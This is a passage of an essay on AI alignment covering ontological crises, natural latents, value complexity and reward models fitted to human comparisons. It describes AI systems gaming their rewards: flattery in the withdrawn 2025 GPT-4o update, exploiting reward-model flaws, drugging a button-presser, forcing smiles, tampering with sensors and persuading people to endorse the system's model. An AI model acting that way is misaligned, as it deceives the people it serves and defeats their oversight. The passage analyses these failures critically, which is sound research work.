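Some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, since examining one tree tells you something about the next. But a person may want ghosts to be happy, and probably nothing in the world corresponds to a ghost's happiness. A system that used this person's model would make bad predictions. If it used a better model, it would have no variable for the ghosts' happiness to plug into her utility function. More data wouldn't help, so the obstacle to translating this variable is one of principle.

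One commenter saw no difficulty, because he can want ghosts to be happy if there are any while believing that there are none. That seems right for someone who cares only a little about ghosts. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives a harder example, in which a person justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please the ghosts of his ancestors. If he learned that there were no ghosts, he might keep these values and give up the explanation. He might instead give up everything he had explained by ghosts and be left with beauty, dancing and physical pleasure. Or he might try to work out which values he would have come to hold anyway.

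A system might be able to predict which of these he would do. But the man doesn't trust his own first reaction, and would want to think carefully, perhaps with help, before anyone treated it as his real values. Another commenter doubted that many people are in this position, because most of a man's motivation to protect his family doesn't depend on a belief in ghosts.

Demski's second example is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep makes someone too tired to see friends. A model of five symptoms needs only five links if it has one hidden cause, but ten if it connects every pair directly. Assuming a hidden cause is therefore convenient even if none exists. People may then come to care about that cause, and want to be rid of depression itself.

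Suppose an AI system had only the detailed model with ten links. It might treat the symptoms better than any doctor, but it would have no variable for depression. Demski doesn't want it to convince people that depression is cured, or to fall back on their cruder model. Many value concepts may be more like depression than like ghosts. "Dignity" might refer to a cluster of things that usually go together in a hospital, such as privacy, being able to refuse treatment and having clean clothes. A better model might contain all of these but have no variable for dignity.

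### Replacing an old model

A single agent can face the same difficulty, called an ontological crisis, when it improves its own world model. The LessWrong entry *ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that depended on it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. After the agent switches to a quantum model, it may have no concept of an atom. The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the room, and the agent might tamper with its sensors.

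His solution is to translate each new state into the old model and use the old utility there. A map φ gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(o | s) that it corresponds to the old state o. The new utility is the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states o.

To find φ, he also introduces a second map, from old states to new ones. If the two maps are good, the agent can use either model to approximate the other's predictions. For example, it can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The maps should also preserve predictions of what the agent will sense. A computer program adds up the errors and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

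De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The program matches the ends to the ends, and the new middle position about equally to the two old positions between the ends. The third column below gives the translated utility, which is what one would hope for. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, in which the old positions had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3.

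| New position | Matching old position | Only the right end counts | Every step to the right counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The two steps in the middle are now worth half as much as the steps at the ends. An agent that wanted to get as far right as possible might prefer equal steps, but the old utilities don't determine this. One reader of de Blanc's paper made a similar complaint about a line of ten positions that turns out to have a hundred. If each new position inherits the utility of the old position that contains it, the agent is indifferent among the ten new positions within each old one. Another reader replied that φ can mix old positions and so smooth out the jumps. The first reader suggested that the designer give the agent further preferences about how to extend its goal, such as a preference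 for smooth functions.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and an unchanged set of sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the search got stuck in several places, and he reports the best of ten runs.

The method also always produces a map, even when no sensible one exists. Suppose a family believes that its floorboards creak when its ancestors' ghosts are angry, and then learns that damp causes the creaking. A map that preserves predictions about creaking would probably match "damp house" to "angry ghosts", so an agent acting for the family would treat repairing the damp as a way to appease the ancestors.

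### Whether different learners form the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if different learners tended to form the same concepts anyway. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent can be sure that another has the information needed to reconstruct its concept. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem uses two conditions:

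- **Mediation:** once you know the latent variable, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

When both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so you can find it from either part. Once you know it, the details of one part don't help you predict the details of the other.

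The proof starts from redundancy, which means that each observation contains the value of Alice's variable. By mediation, anything the two observations share must also be in Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a function of Bob's whichever mediating variable he uses, it must be a function of each observation alone, because Bob could use either observation as his variable. Both directions hold approximately when the conditions are only nearly satisfied.

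Maya's happiness isn't a natural latent if the two observations are single smiles, because one smile leaves a 10% chance of error. But suppose her mood stays the same for two weeks and her smiles on different days are independent given her mood. If Nora counts Maya as happy when she smiles on at least four days out of seven, she will be wrong only about 0.3% of the time, whichever week she uses. Happiness is then very nearly a natural latent over the two weeks. A system that predicts the smiles as Nora does, and whose latent variables explain the connection between the weeks, must contain information that almost determines Maya's mood. The theorem doesn't show where in the system this information is. It also applies only to whatever the smiles reveal, which might be good manners rather than happiness.

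Natural latents don't always exist, and value concepts seem especially likely to lack them. Nora's uncle gives lavish presents but hasn't repaid a loan. Someone who knew only about the presents would call him generous, while someone who knew only about the loan would call him mean, so neither fact alone is enough to work out a single answer. Without a natural latent, the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation, though one might still exist. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions, at least about the observations in question, but people want help from advanced AI systems partly because the systems may predict better than people can.

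As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn new words from a few examples, so the children must already have nearly the right concepts. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

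In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of this similarity came from how researchers had measured it. Some scores rise when networks represent each item with more numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons and two with 48 allow 2,304, so larger networks are more likely to match well by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that a picture no longer went with its own caption, and measuring how much similarity remained by chance.

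After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The same items were still each other's nearest neighbours across networks, but the distances between them differed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the shared structure lies in such relations and extends across the whole space, because networks have in common much of the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

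The most recent analysis leaves the matter open. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links in their data join an item to its nearest neighbour, so they add little evidence of wider agreement. But they also found that correcting the best match among many layers can remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 towards greater similarity into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. Another project found much less agreement about neighbours in larger collections of items. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 100,000 items than among 1,000, and the networks have to make finer distinctions to agree on them.

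Even if two networks agree on which concepts are neighbours, a function like V in the toy model of Nora's values may not carry over from one to the other. Both networks could place "generous" next to "kind" but differ in how far those two words are from "wasteful". V multiplies coordinates by weights, so someone would have to fit new weights for each network.

*SharedSAE* (2026) studied individual concepts by building one dictionary of features for four language models. A single label fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 features examined. The shared features included a scale from positive to negative that worked across languages. Strengthening a feature pushed every model towards the same concept, but its detailed effects on what the models wrote were far from identical. The training method also favours features that work for all four models, and the models all learned from human writing.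 The results are therefore encouraging for translation between language models, but they are little evidence that it would work for a system that learned in some other way.

### Using beliefs that people would endorse

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski objected to designers imposing any general procedure for matching concepts, because people have preferences about how their own values are translated. If a system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and Nora doesn't, its plans may look terrible to her even if it has her utility function exactly right. He concluded that a system should learn how she forms beliefs as well as what she values. If she would trust a machine-learned model after seeing the evidence for it, a system that reasoned from her starting point would come to trust it too.

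Many people dislike this idea because human beliefs are often irrational. Demski replies that he means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. He also thinks people already have experience revising their values when something they cared about turns out not to exist.

This also gives him an answer about depression. A psychiatrist might win a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression that leads to better treatments. Her patient could reasonably trust her judgment of how depressed he is more than his own, even if he couldn't follow the theory. Demski therefore wants systems to use "models which, according to human beliefs, track the things we care about well". Nora would have to believe that the system's estimate of Maya's happiness rises and falls with Maya's happiness. Agreement with Nora's own estimate wouldn't be enough, because the system could achieve that by fooling her.

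Wentworth thinks a general way of matching concepts probably exists, as long as it can report that it has found no match instead of returning a wrong one. He agrees that there is no obviously correct way to handle concepts that have no match, such as the ancestors' ghosts, and this is where Demski's proposal adds the most. The proposal's weakness is that people trust charlatans as well as psychiatrists. Reflection might correct this, but nobody has given an exact account of which beliefs a person would endorse on reflection, and a system that can influence people might persuade them to endorse its model. Demski lists such manipulation as a separate problem, which would remain even if translation worked.

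### A core that every hypothesis must interpret

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, thought Wentworth's set-up failed to account for people learning. A person has no single fixed world model, so her utility function must apply to every hypothesis she might come to believe. Kosoy proposed defining utility on a simple core model that never changes and is deliberately vague about how the world works. Each hypothesis can add any amount of detail, but it must include an interpretation that maps each of its states to a core state, and its predictions must stay within the limits set by the core.

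Suppose the core for Maya has two states, happy and unhappy, with utilities of 1 and 0. Its only other constraint is that if she is happy today, the chance she will be happy tomorrow is between 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis might add that the chance is 0.8 after a good night's sleep and 0.6 after a bad one. This hypothesis has four states, and its interpretation assigns a utility of 1 to both "happy and rested" and "happy and tired". Another hypothesis might explain her moods by brain chemistry. The utility function applies to both hypotheses, whichever is true.

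As in de Blanc's method, the agent translates a detailed state into a simpler one and looks up its utility there. But in Kosoy's model each hypothesis already includes the translation, so the agent never has to invent one during a crisis. The drawback is that the core can't change. A hypothesis on which the chance falls to 0.3 after a bad night is inadmissible, however well it fits the evidence. If the core includes ghosts that are either content or angry, every hypothesis must specify which they are, and the agent can never conclude that there are no ghosts. Someone would therefore have to choose a core general enough to fit future discoveries but specific enough to express what Nora cares about.

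Kosoy also leaves open what happens when hypotheses make identical predictions but differ in how they interpret them. If Maya's quiet evenings are happy under one such hypothesis and unhappy under another, we can't use observations to choose between them.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the system should use the person's own starting beliefs. She argues that the system could still do better than the person, even though the person already acts almost as well as those beliefs allow, because it can have other senses and other means of acting. These include a computer it can program, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

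### Understanding English

A commenter on Wentworth's post thought all this might be unnecessary, because people could pick out the right variables in an advanced AI system's world model by describing them. The system would probably understand very well what people mean in English, and even what a wiser version of them would want their words to mean.

Wentworth replied that the system must also do what people mean. Suppose developers train a system to get a man to press a button as often as possible, and he promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may understand exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects he won't notice until he has pressed the button.

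The commenter accepted this but thought it was a different problem. He imagined an alien who talks with someone about human happiness until they both mean the same thing by it, but who still doesn't care about it. He proposed calling the task of finding the right variables the pointer problem, and the task of making a system care about them the motivation problem. Wentworth answered that even if the right variables exist somewhere in the system, the developers have to know which ones they are, or have some other way to single them out, before they can reward the system for the right thing.

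Wentworth and the commenter agreed on more than this suggests. The commenter described one alien who obeys any order he understands, another who learns only from rewards, and a third whom only brain surgery can change. He concluded that what counts as an adequate pointer depends on how the alien's motives work. In Wentworth's view, the pointers problem arises in all three cases, because the orders, rewards or surgery must pick out the intended thing and nothing else.

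Another participant doubted that shared words guarantee shared concepts. A person's concept of a fusion generator may include safety features, while a system's concept includes only what makes fusion efficient. Physicists kept the word "gravity" through several theories that explained it very differently. A later commenter thought that models such as GPT-4 had more or less solved the problem, because these models interpret a request for the butter as meaning the dish on this table, not some other butter farther away.

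Language models show that a system can learn what people mean in ordinary situations without anyone writing down a definition. This answers much of Wentworth's original question where people share a clear concept. It helps less with ghosts or borderline cases of cruelty, where people themselves don't know what their words should refer to.

Understanding a value also doesn't show that a system will pursue it. A fraudster may understand his victim's wishes better than her family does and still defraud her. Demski also points out that if two systems both produce outputs people approve of, feedback on those outputs can't show which has adopted the intended value and which has learned to predict the feedback. A system could know that Maya's chance of being happy is still 0.5, explain in perfect English why a forced smile doesn't count, and force one anyway because its training rewarded whatever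 raised Nora's estimate.

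## Reward models fitted to human judgments

Developers who train a system with rewards need a function that scores what the system does. They can write one for chess in a single line, because the rules determine who has won. An old argument in AI safety is that nobody can do the same for human values.

### Wishes that nobody can write out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) and again in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). The 2007 essay describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user can specify. A man in a wheelchair wants to rescue his elderly mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he uses a photograph to identify her and specifies that she should be as far as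 possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck.

Each condition added to the wish leaves out something else the man values. He wants his mother alive, but also unburnt, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends. He would let the family dog die to save her, but he wouldn't let just anyone die. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He also points out that a complete description of a person's judgments would be finite, because a brain is finite. The obstacle is therefore the description's length, which doesn't make it impossible to write in principle.

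Arbital's *Complexity of value* divides the argument into three claims: values consist of many independent facts, no short rule generates those facts, and a slightly wrong description can lose nearly all the value. For example, if a system had 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a good life and lacked only the requirement that somebody be conscious, it could fill the world with activity that nobody experiences.

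One reason to think no short rule describes human values is that attempts to write one keep failing. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom and adventure. A system that maximised only happiness would give people freedom only for as long as nothing else made them happier. A weaker argument is that most strings have no short description. Only about one in a trillion trillion strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, because there are so many fewer strings of that length. But evolution and culture didn't produce values at random, and even data that looks random can have a short description. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, for example.

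Millidge replies that an AI system can learn values from text even if nobody can specify them perfectly. He calls values highly compressible and Arbital calls them incompressible, but they mean different things. Arbital means that values would not fit on a page of code, while Millidge means that a network can condense a vast amount of writing about values into something much smaller, though still far longer than a page. Arbital also concludes that AI systems will have to learn values. They disagree about how much harm the remaining errors would do.

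### Barnett's challenge

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. He thought they had expected it to be hard to write an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and that GPT-4 was close to being such a function. He did not claim they had expected an advanced AI system to fail to understand human values.

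Barnett distinguishes such a function from a mere understanding of values. A system that understands values might lie about them or stay silent, and designers could not then use what it knows. But anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and usually get a reasonable judgment, which developers can use in training. Barnett expected later models to also judge images, about as reliably as people do.

One commenter restated this in terms of length. If someone in 2000 had written a 100-line program that specified human values exactly, everyone would have concluded that values were fairly simple. GPT-4 is far longer and less exact, but its description of values must be shorter than the whole network, which also encodes knowledge of chemistry and French. Another commenter was less surprised because he read Yudkowsky as tracing values to the human genome, and he estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand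 times the genome's size. The genome's size wouldn't limit the complexity of values if Millidge is right that most of their content comes from culture.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that it concerns how much information has to go into an AI system's goals, not what the system can predict. In the discussion below the essay, he told Barnett that even a perfect black box for rating outcomes wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how to make a system pursue anything in particular. A designer also can't simply plug a function into a system, because the function has to exist physically, for instance as a person who presses a button. A capable system might discover that drugging the person works as well as pleasing her. Barnett replied that checking work tends to be easier than doing it and that developers can use simpler tools to help them check, so he expected supervisors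 to stay in control.

Others have since argued both sides. In the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, the optimist argues that progress in making machines behave as people intend can't be cleanly separated from progress in making them capable. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, grants that training on human data may leave some traces of human concepts in a system's drives, but warns that "Caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target."

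Byrnes expects failures like the Outcome Pump's to return. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes the good behaviour of current language models to their imitation of people, and predicts that future systems will depend on reinforcement learning instead. Programmers write reward functions in code, not English, so such a system could again follow a specification to the letter.

Barnett's narrow claim seems historically right to me. Several programs can now give sensible verdicts on arbitrary descriptions, which none could do in 2007.

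But the Outcome Pump searches every possible future for the one that scores highest, and a function that judges ordinary cases as well as a person does may fail when used in such a search. Reward models provide a way to test this, because developers optimise systems against them.

### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to give an answer a numerical score, and often hard to write a good answer themselves. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model, and asks which is better. Readers can usually choose, even if they couldn't have written either poem.

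Developers turn such choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. The probability is 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which produces a single number instead of predicting the next word. For each comparison, the training loss is

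−ln P(the rater prefers the answer she chose).

Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If a rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she chooses B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the network to reduce the loss, so each choice of A widens the gap and each choice of B narrows it, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the other choice. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, these effects cancel, because 73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73. The gap therefore settles where the predicted share matches the actual one. Because the same network scores every text, these choices also affect the scores of poems that nobody has rated.

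A fitted reward model is a computable function from language to real numbers. It ranks all the texts it can take as input, completely and transitively, so a utility function over descriptions in words can exist. This is consistent with Millidge, who predicted learned functions of this kind, but it doesn't establish what the numbers represent.

A reward model's scores measure how predictably people choose between two options, not how much the choice matters. If 99% of raters prefer a letter without a typing error to the same letter with one, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If only 73% prefer the correct one of two diagnoses, because the others can't tell which is correct, the gap is about 1, although a correct diagnosis matters more. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility would instead reflect what risks someone would take to get an outcome.

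The scores also can't be compared across requests. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about goldfish would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine whether a good poem is worth more than a good diagnosis. Raters also see only the text of an answer, so someone who rates advice to Ruth can judge whether it sounds wise but doesn't know how her father will be a year later.

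### When raters disagree

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and each always chooses the one they prefer. Sixty prefer A slightly, with a strength of 1, and 40 prefer B strongly, with a strength of 10. The reward model is fitted only to these choices, so it scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, assuming one person's units can be compared with another's. Adding raters wouldn't help, because their choices don't reveal how strongly they feel.

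People's mistakes would reveal a little about how strong their preferences are. If each person chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, those with a weak preference for A would choose it only 73% of the time, while the others would almost always choose B. A would then win about 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores would correctly rank B above A, but by only 0.25 instead of 3.4.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the data omit something that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is or what instructions she received, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, which is how often each option beats the others on average. They call the missing information "hidden context".

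This can produce odd results. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If raters compare every pair equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than A's, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If the data left out answer C, which is nobody's first choice, A would score higher.

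Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates that a factor missing from the data is dividing the raters. They tested this on data in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A system that avoided answers with a wide range was harder to trick into giving harmful ones. But the range doesn't determine how much weight each group should get. A developer who uses the standard method is combining the raters' judgments by Borda's rule, perhaps without knowing it.

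If the majorities form a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin, the reward model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split every time. Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each answer several numbers. In the simplest case, an answer A has coordinates (a₁, a₂), and the formula for its advantage over B is

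a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the three answers lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each has an advantage of 0.87 over the next and so wins 70% of the time. This function is as exact and computable as a reward model, but it takes two texts as input and isn't a utility function. There is also no best answer to aim for. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a system to win at least half its comparisons against any rival. In this example, the system would give each answer a third of the time.

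### How well the scores predict people's choices

The reward models for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, predicted about 72% of the choices of the raters who had supplied the training data, and about 70% of the choices of new raters. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison divided them in the same proportion, 73% agreement would mean that 84% chose the more popular answer, so no score could predict more than 84% of individual choices.

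Later models do better, but how much better depends on the test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which learned from 26 million comparisons, scored about 86% on RewardBench 2 but only about 80% on choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Many RewardBench 2 questions have a correct answer, whereas the visitors' choices also reflect taste.

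Reward models with similar accuracy can still have quite different values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The rankings differed considerably between models and changed with the framing of the question, much as people's choices did in the disease problem. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), traced some of the differences to the language models the reward models were built from. Even when trained on the same comparisons, reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about warmth and relationships.

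The starting network matters because a finite set of judgments has to be extended to new cases, and the network's concepts determine how. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analyse a learner that predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to actions people have already rated. With two rated actions that are equally similar to the new one, the prediction is

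c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s),

where y₁ and y₂ are the ratings, s is the similarity between the rated actions, and c is their similarity to the new one. Suppose a robot gets −2 for stealing sweets and −3 for stealing a bicycle, and s is 0.5. If it places keeping a lost purse at a similarity of 0.6 to both, it predicts 0.6 × (−5) / 1.5 = −2. If it places the purse at 0.15, it predicts only −0.5, and may keep the purse.

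Wynn and her co-authors also tested this with 50 actions described in words. A learner repeatedly chose from ten of them and received rewards based on people's moral ratings. Learners whose similarity judgments were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on new actions. The results held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), proposes a way to handle new cases besides similarity. He argues that people's values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some values from others. Someone who knows that Ruth wants her father to be comfortable can infer that she would welcome a good nurse, without seeing her choose one. De Font-Reaulx thinks simple utility functions have obscured this structure, because they list what a person values without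 the reasons that connect those values.

### Optimising against the score

A reward model can judge most answers accurately and still be dangerous to optimize against. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is persuasive nonsense, and the reward model scores it above everything else but ranks all other answers perfectly. The model then ranks about 998 of every 1,000 random pairs correctly. A system that writes ten answers and submits the highest-scoring one will submit nonsense 1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and to more than 99% with 5,000.

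Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022 using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised other systems to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for these systems' outputs rose at first and then fell. The decline was less severe when the smaller models had more parameters or were trained on more comparisons.

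The problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the extra reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and a trial with users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The thumbs-up ratings did express users' preferences, but like Nora's estimate of Maya's happiness, they could rise without any improvement in what people cared about.

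Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor guide for training. If the model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a system is likely to produce, the system learns very slowly, and it may learn better from a less accurate model whose scores vary more.

Millidge thinks any system that looks for highly valued actions will inevitably also search for flaws in its own reward model, and he lists resistance to this among the main unsolved problems of alignment. Developers reduce the risk by penalising a system for moving too far from the model it started as, and by collecting new comparisons as its answers change. No one has proved that every learned score has exploitable flaws, but a finite set of comparisons can't rule them out in texts unlike any that people have rated. How much this matters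 depends on how hard the system searches, so Barnett could be right about today's chatbots while Yudkowsky is right about a system closer to an Outcome Pump.

### Utility functions fitted to a model's own choices

The same statistics can describe what a language model itself prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from gifts of money to political events, and asked models many times which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula in which every utility has a mean μ and a variance σ²:

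P(the model prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The researchers also calculated how the models traded one good against another, and found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it would presumably have denied this if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and propose changing those systems to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

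Later studies cast doubt on how stable these choices are. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' expressed preferences varied greatly with the question's format, and that small changes in method could reverse a study's conclusions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make in specific situations, and found that a minor change to the prompt often changed which option a model preferred.

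Averaging over the two orders can hide some of this instability, because a model that always picks the first option ends up at exactly 50%, the same as an indifferent model. Forcing a choice also rules out the answer that two lives are equally valuable. A utility function may then fit the averages well even though the individual answers depend on the wording, much as one function might fit the gamblers' choices and another the prices they gave.

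These models learned their concepts mostly from text, as Millidge thinks people learn theirs, and their choices were nearly transitive as long as the wording stayed the same. Concepts learned from language can therefore support a consistent ranking. The choices changed when the wording changed, as one would expect if the ranking applies to descriptions and not to the outcomes they describe.

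## Representing values in language instead of numbers

A reward model turns everything a rater thought about an answer into one number. Some researchers think this is the wrong format for values, however well the number predicts her next choice, because it leaves out her reasons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue this at length. They call the usual approach to alignment "preferentist", and find that most versions of it assume at least two of these theses:

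- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system aligned with one person does as much as it can to satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people does as much as it can to satisfy their combined preferences.

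Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four as general claims, partly because preferences can be incomplete, as Priya's are. They also point out that many utility functions would take too much computation to maximise consistently in practice, so an agent with limited time may do better with rough rules. But they accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price.

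### The reasons behind a preference

A preference only ranks two options. Suppose Ruth takes the job near her father, and the distant employer then offers to fly her home every weekend. An assistant can't predict from her choice alone whether the offer would change her mind. The flights might be enough if she is mainly worried that her father is lonely, but they hardly help if she wants to be able to reach him when he falls at night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system needs information about how people construct their preferences from reasons and values to predict what they would endorse in new situations.

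One could keep the utility function and give it these reasons as inputs, with one weight for night-time emergencies and another for loneliness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this but have two objections. First, it assumes that people can always trade one value against another, but Priya can't. Second, it treats values as features that a system can observe directly in a situation. Judging whether an act was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act helped them do it. The second objection is weaker, because a function can take the result of a complicated judgment as its input. It shows only that the inputs are hard to obtain, and a language model might supply them.

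Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead describe a decision in three stages. Ruth first evaluates the jobs separately by each value that matters to her, such as loyalty and financial prudence. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can in her present circumstances, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses based on whatever ranking she has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a model of how people decide and don't propose it as a design for AI systems.

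The values in the first stage are mostly what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a farmer cruel claims that he makes animals suffer without a good reason, and also condemns him for it. "Bad" is a thin concept, because it evaluates without describing much. Someone told only that the farmer is bad doesn't know whether he beats his dogs or cheats at cards.

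The description in a thick concept such as cruelty is hard to separate from the evaluation. A vet who sets a dog's broken leg on a mountainside without anaesthetic may hurt the dog more than a farmer who kicks it, but she isn't cruel, because she has a good reason. Anyone who applies the word "cruel" to a new case therefore has to judge which reasons excuse causing pain, and a list of physical features doesn't include that judgment.

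A score omits the description of the act being scored. If cruelly injuring a dog and breaking a promise both score −10, the scores don't show that the dog needs a vet and that the person who was let down is owed an apology.

### Standards for a role

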